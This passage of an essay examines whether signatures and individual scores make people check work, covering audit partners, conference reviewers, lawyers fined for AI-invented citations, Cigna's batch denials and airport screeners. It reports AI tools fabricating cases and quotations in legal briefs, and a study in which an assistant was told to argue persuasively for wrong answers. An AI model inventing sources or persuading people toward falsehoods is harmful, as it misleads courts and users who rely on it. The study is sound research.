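With the two American groups, eight of nine measures of quality showed no significant effect. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner relative to good news. Unusual accruals fell in some riskier cases, such as companies with weak internal controls, but the other measures did not consistently confirm an improvement.

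The American study could have missed a small benefit, but it was large enough to detect an effect of the size that Carcello and Li estimated for Britain. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the largest fall in unusual accruals that fits the data is less than half of the British estimate.

### Why the British and American results could differ

British partners sign a document that investors read, whereas American partners are named in a database that few investors may open. American partners also faced more pressure before their names were published, because investors can bring class actions and the regulator can punish partners personally. If British partners started with less pressure, signing could have made more difference to them. The American result would then resemble that of the professional pilots, who may have felt accountable before the researchers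 warned them.

The British improvement may also be less certain than it appears. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared British companies with companies in four European markets that had required signatures earlier. It found that unusual accruals increased after the British rule, the opposite of what Carcello and Li reported. The rule took effect during the financial crisis, which affected some countries more than others, so the choice of comparison countries could easily change the result. For the same reason, the increase does not prove that signatures encouraged manipulation.

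A Dutch study gives some support to the sceptics. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits from before and after partners had to sign, both with each other and with British audits. They found no substantial change in quality. Dutch partners did sign their names, so the American form can't be the only reason for weak results.

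Naming partners may have made them more cautious without making them more accurate. Auditors must warn investors when they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors issued more of these warnings after the American rule, but more of the warnings were also false alarms. A partner who fails to warn of a bankruptcy may face angry investors, while a needless warning mainly upsets the client.

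Journal reviewers seem, if anything, to have become more lenient when named, while auditors became more severe. Both changes make sense if people move towards the mistake their new audience is less likely to punish. A company that publishes its managers' names should therefore check whether the managers change more correct figures as well as more wrong ones.

### What publicity adds to a name already on file

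An accounting firm can read a partner's working papers, question him about a decision and reduce his pay, but the public can do none of these things. Publishing the partner's name lets more people know who led the audit, but it doesn't give them a standard for judging how well he did it.

Investors could develop a standard for judging partners over time, because the American database shows every public company a partner audits and they can connect those names with later corrections to the accounts. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which investors were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had corrected its accounts. But they cite early evidence that share trading barely reacted when the regulator published partners' names. A study of the first year can't measure the effect of a reputation that takes several years to build.

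Publicity might also matter more when internal supervision fails. A firm may tolerate a careless partner who brings in large fees, and outsiders can object only if they know who he is. In the safety report example, the regulator might notice that the same manager had approved three faulty reports, even if the company preferred to ignore it.

These studies are consistent with the cheering experiments, in which microphones made people identifiable for the first time. Somebody could already identify the journal reviewers and audit partners before their names were published. A company that does not know which manager checked which report might therefore gain more from recording the managers' names than the journals gained from publishing reviewers' names. Once it has the names, finding out what each manager missed will probably make more difference than printing the names on the cover.

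### Penalties at machine-learning conferences

The large machine learning conferences, which publish most of the field's important papers, rely on authors to review one another's work. Organisers know the reviewers' names but do not reveal them to the authors. Since 2025, several conferences have used this knowledge to punish reviewers who neglect their duties, sometimes by rejecting the reviewers' own papers.

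In 2025, CVPR, a computer vision conference, let the researchers who supervise reviewing flag a review as "highly irresponsible". The organisers could then reject any paper that reviewer had submitted. ICCV, another vision conference, threatened the same penalty for missing the deadline. Reviewers had for years expected an unofficial grace period. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, could also withhold the reviews of a reviewer's own paper until they had finished reviewing.

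The organisers have used these powers sparingly:

- CVPR rejected 19 papers in 2025 that it would otherwise have accepted, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*.
- NeurIPS rejected papers in 11 confirmed cases of gross negligence. It had 20,518 reviewers that year, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).
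- EMNLP, a conference on language processing, rejected 82 of its 8,174 submissions, or about 1%, according to a report by CSPaper, a forum for researchers.

These figures count punishments and don't measure whether reviewing improved. Eleven cases among more than 20,000 reviewers could mean that the threat worked, or that supervisors rarely noticed or reported bad reviews. NeurIPS expected a significant share of papers to receive more responsible and timely reviews, but it said so when announcing the policy, before there were any results. CVPR has kept the penalty for 2026. To learn whether it helps, a conference could threaten a random half of its reviewers with the penalty and compare how many deliberately planted weaknesses each half found.

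The penalties have one advantage over a published name, which is that an experienced researcher reads and judges the review. But the standard is low. A supervisor can recognise a late review or a few lines of filler without studying the paper, but may pass a fluent review that overlooks a fatal error. Reviewers who fear only the label "highly irresponsible" may do just enough to avoid it, as Harkins's students did when they had an easy target. ACL Rolling Review, which manages reviewing for EMNLP and related conferences, also gives reviewers some reason to aim higher. It publicly recognises its best reviewers, who may also win free online attendance at a conference.

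## Lawyers and insurance doctors who signed without checking

American judges can also fine lawyers for signing a document without checking its legal claims, and the public can read the order. Lawyers know this before they sign, so they have a stronger reason to check than most people who click "I accept".

### Three signatures and eight invented cases

In January 2025, lawyers for a family suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming to keep certain evidence out of the trial. They cited nine earlier court decisions, eight of which did not exist. The court's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) established what each of the three lawyers who signed the request had done.

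Rudwin Ayala drafted the filing and uploaded it to an AI platform that his firm, Morgan & Morgan, had apparently launched for its own use. He asked the platform to add case law and did not look up the cases it supplied. He said he had never used AI this way before. His supervisor, Michael Morgan, had suggested one of the requests to the court but did not see the draft. Taly Goody, the local lawyer who had sponsored the other two so that they could appear in Wyoming, did not see it either. The filing carried all three lawyers' electronic signatures, and neither Morgan nor Goody claimed that Ayala had signed for them without permission.

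The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. Morgan and Goody, who had checked nothing, each had to pay $1,000.

The signers could have seen that something was wrong without any special skill. The invented citations lacked page references and full dates, and the judge thought a reader could have noticed this without knowing that Ayala had used AI. The signers were therefore better placed to catch the errors than the manager who can't check the figure on page 30 because he has no test data.

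Walmart's side raised the problem a week after the filing. Ayala learned of it only when the judge demanded an explanation, eight days later.

### The duty that comes with a lawyer's signature

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person who signs a filing in an American civil case certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, existing law supports its legal claims or there is a serious argument for changing the law. They must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

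Rule 11 requires lawyers to inquire before signing, so a lawyer who knows of no errors because he never looked has broken the rule. An attestation that covers only what the signer knows would let him sign truthfully without checking.

The judge asked what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so good intentions did not excuse the Wyoming lawyers. They also could not delegate the duty. Morgan and Goody had relied on Ayala's experience. The judge found this understandable in Morgan's case, but irrelevant to whether they had broken the rule. He compared them to people who sign a contract without reading it and are still bound by it.

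In theory, Rule 11 turns a shared task into an individual one, since each signer must inquire regardless of what the others do. The rule sets a standard for judges to apply to that inquiry, but it doesn't give anyone a way to observe it.

The fines also give only a modest incentive to check. Suppose one filing in 100 contains an invented case and the other side always notices. A co-signer who would face a $1,000 fine saves an average of $10 per filing by checking, which is 90 seconds of work for a lawyer who charges $400 an hour. Public embarrassment may hurt him far more than the fine, but it gives him a reason to check only if he thinks the risk is real when he signs.

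### Five signatures and no check

A more recent case had five signers. Lexos Media, which owns patents on changing a computer cursor's appearance, sued the retailer Overstock in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. In July 2025 Lexos's lawyers filed two briefs containing false citations. The court's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) gives each lawyer's account of what he did.

| Signer | What he did before the filing | Fine |
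|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyer who wrote most of the faulty text | Used ChatGPT to find cases and did not verify them | $5,000 |
| Lead attorney | Did not read either brief | $3,000 |
| Senior colleague at the lead attorney's firm | Did not read either brief and was abroad on holiday | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer | Read both briefs on the day they were due but looked up no citations | $1,000 |
| Junior associate at the lead attorney's firm | Wrote other sections and made minor edits to the faulty text | None |

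The drafter had practised law for more than 30 years. In one request, he told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting cases. The actual judge found 11 problems in one brief, including a nonexistent case, invented quotations from real cases and real cases that did not support the argument. Some of these errors also appeared in the second brief.

Each of the other signers relied on somebody else. The lead attorney and his senior colleague left both briefs to the drafter. The local lawyer relied on the drafter and on the associate, whose superiors had not asked him to check the drafter's legal research. Lawyers at the lead attorney's firm suggested that they had no reason to suspect invented cases because the firm banned AI, but the ban did not apply to the drafter, who worked for himself.

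This looks like social loafing, but poor coordination may explain much of it. Nobody had the job of looking up the citations, so five conscientious lawyers might each have assumed that someone else was doing it. We also don't know how carefully the co-signers would have checked a brief they were handling alone. The two drafters, who knew where their citations had come from and had the most responsibility for them, didn't check them either.

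The local lawyer had found and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, so he was capable of checking. This time nothing looked suspicious to him, and a reader who checks only what looks odd will miss an invented quotation that looks normal.

Overstock's lawyers discovered the errors and listed them in a table in their reply. Eight days later, the Lexos side asked permission to correct one of the briefs. The judge did not notice the problem until she reviewed that request several months later.

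She found that all five had broken Rule 11 but imposed no further sanction on the associate, whose superiors had put him in an "untenable position". She also ordered the drafter and the lead attorney to introduce procedures for verifying citations and to describe them in writing to the court. This order may do more than the fines because it makes someone responsible for checking citations, which nobody was before.

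Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026) puts the total at $12,000 for the four fined lawyers.

### Why the count cannot settle whether signatures work

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported a total of 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The total was about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

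Most of these cases involve people who represent themselves. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. In federal civil cases, Rule 11 also applies to people without a lawyer, but they may not know what they commit to by signing.

The total has more than tripled in 11 months, but that doesn't show that signatures fail to make people check. A running total can never fall, and nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so we can't calculate the share that contain invented cases. If 100 of 10,000 AI-assisted filings contained invented cases one year and 500 of 100,000 did the next, the share would halve even though the count rose fivefold.

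The count also depends on how hard people look, and lawyers have more reason to check their opponents' citations after several well-known scandals. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, notes that the database covers only decisions in which a court discussed invented citations. Some entries record only a warning. By Vaquill's count in October 2026, 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

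Court decisions also omit the times when Rule 11 worked, such as when a lawyer looks up a citation because her name will be on the brief and deletes it when she finds nothing. To measure the effect of signatures, researchers would need to compare similar filings with and without them, but the rule requires a signature on every filing.

The number of new cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI, so it does not prove that fines have made lawyers careful. The latest figures may also rise as more decisions come to light. In the Lexos case, the order came almost seven months after the filing.

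Even if AI invented fewer cases, it might not make fewer errors. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. An opponent can prove within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has no reason to complain about a mistake that helps his own side. So a careless signer is less likely to be caught when the AI makes subtler mistakes.

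Some courts have tried making the promise more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's rules requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Even this promise depends on the signer's honesty and memory. The Lexos drafter said he had meant to check and may have thought he already had.

### Denials in batches

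A lawyer's opponents have a reason to read what the lawyer signs. By contrast, the American health insurer Cigna had a system in which doctors signed decisions that few people were likely to challenge, according to a March 2023 report by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum. The reporters used internal documents and interviews with former employees.

Cigna's PxDx algorithm, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each illness. If a test or treatment did not match the patient's diagnosis, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. The doctor signed off on denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on 50 denials.

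Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, the full working time of more than 70 doctors over those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken her more than a year of working around the clock at five minutes each.

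No doctor, however motivated, could have read the files at that rate. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He said manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. The system was therefore designed to work without checking, which saved money. The lawyers' failure to check was a lapse, and their firms had no reason to want it.

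Cigna kept detailed records of the doctors' work and sent them a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Each doctor's output was identifiable and somebody could judge it, but Cigna measured speed. This is much like the flight experiment in which students accountable for their speed made as many errors as students accountable for nothing.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to elaborate. Cigna also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not prevent anyone from receiving care.

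One of the patients was himself a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed that he was deficient. The letter carried a medical director's name, so he knew who had signed the decision. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

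Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial. If that was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never be re-examined, so nobody knows how many were wrong. ProPublica later reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, had pointed to a reversal rate of about 80% in another kind of insurance decision, prior authorisation. We can't infer PxDx's error rate from that figure, partly because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

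### Lawsuits and new laws

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that state law entitled them to a proper review of each insurance claim. The judge later rejected some of their legal claims but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

The case had not gone to trial by August 2026, when both sides signed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna was under way in Connecticut.

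Several states have passed laws about who may deny a claim. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and bars software from doing so. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

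PxDx denials already carried a doctor's signature, so a law that only requires a doctor to make the decision might change little. Arizona requires individual review, which is harder to reconcile with signing 50 denials at once, but a doctor could still open each file for a few seconds and claim to have complied. To detect this, a regulator would need to look at review times or have other doctors re-decide a sample of the claims.

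### Who looked, and why

Everyone knew who had signed the briefs and the denial letters, but it was outsiders who exposed the failures. Opposing lawyers found the invented cases, and a persistent patient, an independent reviewer and reporters with leaked records revealed the unchecked denials.

The outsiders had very different chances of success. An opposing lawyer is paid to find faults in a brief and can look up any case it cites. A patient with a $350 bill may not know that anyone should have read his file, and an appeal can take months of effort. Signing should make a lawyer more careful than an insurance doctor, because someone is more likely to check the lawyer's work.

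Cigna's managers could see how fast the doctors worked from their own scorecards, but they had no reason to object because denials saved money. So an organisation's records may not protect anyone if the only people who see them benefit from poor checking. In the safety report example, the regulator may need to see the company's review times as well as the managers' names.

### The moral crumple zone

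In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

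If Elish is right, a signature could make matters worse. It gives an organisation someone to blame, which reduces the pressure to fix whatever made checking impossible. The organisation may even prefer a powerless reviewer, since giving reviewers real power would take time and money.

The objection applies much more to some people in this section than to others. Morgan and Goody could have asked for the draft, looked up nine citations and refused to sign, so it is hard to call them powerless. The Lexos associate had much less freedom, because checking the brief properly would have meant second-guessing a lawyer with decades more experience. The judge took this into account and did not fine him, but she still named him in a public order.

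The insurance doctors fit Elish's description best in one way, because they had neither the time nor the patient files to make a real decision. But the California lawsuit is against Cigna, not the doctors who signed. A named person does not always take the blame, particularly when outsiders can see how the organisation designed the work.

In Wyoming, by contrast, only the individuals paid. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, but the judge decided not to pursue Morgan & Morgan, even though its own platform had apparently produced the invented cases, because the firm had trained staff not to use the platform as Ayala did. The firm had also added a notice that users must verify the results. The notice may be useful, but it resembles the responsibility statements that made little difference to the students playing recruiters, and it leaves the user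 to take the blame if this happens again.

### When a signature can work

Elish's objection is to giving people responsibility without power. It does not rule out signatures from people who have the time to check, access to the evidence and the authority to refuse. Spatola (2026) makes a similar case about government agencies in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, arguing that they should find out whether careful review is realistic under time pressure and whether officials can overrule a system in practice as well as on paper.

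An organisation can test these conditions before asking reviewers to sign by name. It can start by multiplying the number of decisions by the time a careful check takes, then comparing the total with the hours available. A manager who must approve twenty 60-page reports in a 40-hour week has two minutes per page, even if she does nothing else. If a careful check takes five minutes per page, her signature can't mean she has checked everything. The organisation should then give her fewer reports or ask her to sign only for the pages she has read.

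Access is also easy to test by picking a figure from a report and asking the manager to show where it came from. Authority is harder to judge, because managers may have a formal right to refuse that they can't use in practice. If nobody has refused in a year, either the work is excellent or people don't feel free to object. The company could check what happened to the last person who delayed a report, and whether a junior manager can refuse without first persuading the colleague who drafted it.

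These conditions make checking possible, but Morgan and Goody met all of them and checked nothing. Someone else still has to review the work often enough that signers expect a review.

A court could check for invented citations cheaply. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a tool that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. If a court ran every brief through such a tool on arrival, lawyers could no longer rely on their opponents to overlook invented citations. A person would have to look into the flagged citations, because a real case may be missing from the database. The tool also can't check whether a real case supports the argument, so someone would still have to read the case.

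## Individual accuracy scores: airport screeners, clinicians and people checking AI

Nobody gave the lawyers or the insurance doctors a regular count of the mistakes they had let through. Airport screeners are security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage. Their employer's software adds fake weapons to the images, and screeners can learn within seconds that they have missed a fake.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

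Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' baggage that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon to between 1% and 4% of the bags on the screen. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the image of the weapon disappears and the screener inspects the real bag again. A screener who doesn't respond in time sees a message that he has missed a fake weapon.

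Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe a different version for baggage in the aircraft's hold. Because those screeners often work out of sight of the passengers, the software can show them an image of a complete bag that doesn't exist. It can also show them harmless bags, so false alarms can be counted.

The system stores each screener's hits and misses. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports that the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Screeners are therefore identifiable, and their supervisors have a standard to judge them by. Cymek's plant operators checked more merely because they expected feedback, whereas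 screeners also receive feedback and could learn from it.

It is hard to tell whether individual accuracy scores improve screeners' detection. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The average detection rate rose over the four years. Feedback may have contributed, but so may experience, other training and better recruitment. Screeners may also have come to recognise the fakes. The airport's two types of X-ray machine each drew on about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. The average screener saw 345 fakes every six months, or more than 2,700 in four years, so many of the images must have become familiar.

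The study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without feedback. An airport could create one by recording every screener's hits and misses but switching off the feedback messages for a randomly chosen half. Covert tests with real weapons would then show whether the messages had helped.

### How much a score reveals about a person

Before an airport retrains people with low scores, it needs to know that the scores reflect ability more than luck. Psychologists call this reliability. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people and the rest comes from chance.

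Hofer and Schwaninger estimated reliability by comparing each person's detection rates on even and odd days. Among 333 screeners of cabin baggage, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. Comparing successive months gave higher correlations, but none above 0.58. Among 74 screeners of hold baggage, the correlation between even and odd days was 0.70 with one month of data and above 0.9 with six.

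The fake weapons in cabin baggage were so easy to spot that nearly everyone caught most of them, so screeners' scores differed little. Luck also affected cabin scores more than hold scores, because the software placed each weapon at random in whatever bag was passing. One screener might see a knife against a folded shirt, and another might see the same knife behind a tangle of cables. Hold screeners saw harder images, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag.

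Buser and colleagues later worked out how many fakes a cabin screener would have to see for the scores to reach a given reliability.

| Reliability | Fakes needed per screener, first six months | Fakes needed per screener, last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers roughly doubled because screeners' detection rates had become more alike and so harder to tell apart. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. In the last six months, 82% of screeners had seen too few fakes to reach 0.8, and none had seen enough to reach 0.9.

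A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as a talent for spotting fakes. Buser and colleagues therefore compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for fakes. So the scores help to identify stronger and weaker screeners but exaggerate how many real items they would find. An earlier study was less encouraging, finding a correlation of 0.31 between scores and covert test results in one data set and none in another.

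### What 16 out of 20 means

Suppose the company with the safety reports plants 20 errors over a month and a manager catches 16. Her score is 80%, but with a different 20 errors she might have caught 13 or 19. A Wilson interval gives the range of true detection rates that fit her result reasonably well. If *p* is the share she caught and *n* is the number planted, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

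where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, this is (0.896 ± 0.200)/1.192, or about 58% to 92%. The manager could be missing two errors in five or fewer than one in ten.

| Errors caught | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

The first row shows roughly what the company would learn from a year of real errors. If one report in 50 contains a serious error and the manager reads 20 reports a month, she will read about five reports with serious errors a year, and would need more than 20 years to read 100. Even then, the company would know only about the errors she caught and those somebody discovered later, so her score would be too high.

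Real errors are still worth recording. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies log each defect in AI-generated research work, how serious it was, and whether someone found it during review, afterwards or only once the work was in use. Such a log combines many people's work, so it could reveal a weakness in the company's reviewing, but it would take far too long to give a useful score for one manager.

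Ranking reviewers on a small number of planted errors is especially misleading. Suppose ten reviewers all have a true detection rate of 80% and each receives 20 planted errors. There is about a 60% chance that at least one will catch 13 or fewer, and about a 50% chance that at least one will catch 19 or more. A company that retrained the low scorer and promoted the high scorer would be acting on a difference caused by chance.

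Real reviewers differ, so suppose their true detection rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points around an average of 80%. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 8.9 points to a score based on 20 errors, and 4 points to one based on 100. Reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, so it would be 36/(36 + 80), or 0.31, with 20 errors and 36/(36 + 16), or 0.69, with 100. The second figure is close to the reliability of 0.7 that the airport got from about 100 fakes in its first years.

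With one planted error per report on average, the manager would need five months to reach 100. In the meantime, the company can show her the errors she missed. If three of her four misses were wrong units, she can watch for those, even though her score is still too imprecise to compare with anyone else's.

### Reviewers who flag everything

A manager who queried every figure would get a perfect score, so the company also has to count how often a manager queries correct figures (the false alarm rate). Psychologists combine the hit rate and the false alarm rate in a measure of sensitivity called *d*′, which is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve.

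| Reviewer | Planted errors flagged | Correct figures flagged | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Flags nearly everything | 98% | 97% | 0.2 |

The last reviewer has the highest hit rate of the three, but her *d*′ indicates that she can barely tell a wrong figure from a right one. In another paper, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend using *d*′ together with a related measure, *A*′, because their data did not fully fit the assumptions behind *d*′.

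Airports have struggled to count false alarms in cabin baggage. In the 2005 study, individual screeners reported a weapon in 0% to 19% of the bags to which the software had added none. Some of the screeners with high detection rates may have pressed the button more often. But some of these alarms were justified, because the bag contained a real prohibited item. Buser and colleagues add that many were about liquids or electronics that passengers had packed incorrectly.

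The company would face the same difficulty whenever a manager queried a figure that nobody had altered. She might be wrong, or she might have found a real mistake, so someone would have to check each query before counting it against her.

Even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of unnecessary work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If only five in every 100 ratings were wrong, experts with these rates would catch about two of the errors and object to nine or ten correct ratings, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken.

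### When the usual answer is "nothing wrong"

Immediate feedback can also discourage people from reporting rare errors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets that were either rare or present about half the time. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, so they missed more of them. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not reliably change.

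The shift was considerably larger in studies that told people after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn that they were right to report nothing, which may teach them to expect nothing. The evidence comes mostly from comparing different studies, and smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be weaker. Feedback given only after a block of searches had no such effect, but all six of those comparisons came from one publication.

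Threat image projection avoids some of this problem because cabin screeners see no message when they correctly pass a bag. The company could similarly give managers their results once a month instead of confirming every page they approve. It could also give them occasional short practice sessions with many errors and immediate feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which such sessions made people more willing to report a target, and the effect lasted into later searches where targets were rare again. In a mammography task, however, exaggerating people's misses made them report cancer too readily.

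### Doctors who see their own figures

Far more evidence about individual scores comes from health care, where hospitals and health services measure how often professionals follow recommended practice and show them the results. Researchers call this audit and feedback. The 2025 update of Cochrane's systematic review *Audit and feedback* covers 292 randomised studies published up to June 2020. Most participants were doctors, and the feedback was most often about prescribing and ordering tests.

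The median result was an improvement of 2.7 percentage points. Results varied widely, and about a quarter showed no improvement or a decline. The average, weighted towards larger studies, was 6.2 points. If 60% of a doctor's prescriptions followed the guidelines before the feedback, about 63% would follow them afterwards going by the median, and 66% going by the weighted average. The gain is modest, but it may be worthwhile because feedback can reach thousands of doctors cheaply.

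Feedback worked better when it concerned the individual's own practice and not the team's, which fits the research on loafing. It also worked better when:

- the recipient had more room to improve
- it compared the recipient with top performers or a benchmark
- it came from a respected colleague the recipient already knew
- it involved discussion as well as written figures
- it included a specific plan for improvement

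Comparing people with the average of all their colleagues made no significant difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, contrary to what the reviewers expected. Most of these findings come from comparing studies, so other differences between the studies may explain them. Many studies also combined feedback with training or reminders.

Comparing people with top performers may be riskier when they share a task. Doctors mostly treat their own patients, so a colleague's excellent record gives them no reason to prescribe less carefully. But the three managers read the same report, so publishing the best one's score could encourage the others to free ride. The company could instead give each manager an anonymous benchmark, such as the detection rate of the best reviewers in another department.

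Feedback on prescribing can also be easier to act on than feedback on checking. A doctor who learns that she prescribes too many antibiotics can prescribe fewer the next day, but a manager who learns that she misses half of all errors may not know how to find them. The advice that comes with her score is therefore more important.

### Feedback that makes people worse

A much older analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), covers feedback in all kinds of work and combines 607 results based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this.

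Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves. On this theory, telling a manager that she missed two wrong units in chapter 3 should help more than telling her that she came last of three. Cochrane's finding about top performers shows that comparisons with others can still help, perhaps by making clear that a better result is possible. Both analyses give a company reason not to assume that its scores are useful. It could introduce them for a random half of its reviewers first and see which half catches more errors.

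### Feedback to people checking AI

People checking AI can be told about their own accuracy or the AI's, and the two may have different effects. A reviewer has a reason to check more carefully if she learns that she missed four errors, but a reason to trust the AI less if she learns that it was wrong four times.

Experimenters often provide both at once. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered reasoning questions with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that had been told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, students gave a final answer and learned whether they were right. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student's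 original answer.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Students who received feedback learned something about the assistant. In a repeat of the experiment with 128 students and no feedback, an assistant with a perfect record was no more persuasive than one that had always been wrong.

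But even with feedback, most students gave in to an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers had chosen a final question that each student felt unsure about, which probably made them easier to persuade. The conversations also didn't make students more accurate on that question. Across all three groups, 51% had the right answer before the fifth conversation and 47% afterwards.

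Students received feedback on their own answers, but because there were only two possible answers, it also revealed whether the AI assistant had been right. The experiment can't show whether students responded to their own mistakes or to the assistant's. In a clearer test, one group would learn only how many of their own decisions were right, a second group only how often the assistant was right, and a third group both.

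In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them a summary of their own performance. This encouraged participants to use the algorithm's advice selectively. The result is a good argument for showing a manager the AI system's error rate beside her own score, because she needs both to decide when to defer to it.

In other experiments, people receive information only about the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people warned about mistakes said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of people who were not warned. These people did not learn how many mistakes they had personally missed. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) also concerns telling people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses. Its participants saw how many correct decisions they and the AI had made together only after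 completing all 40, too late to change how they worked.

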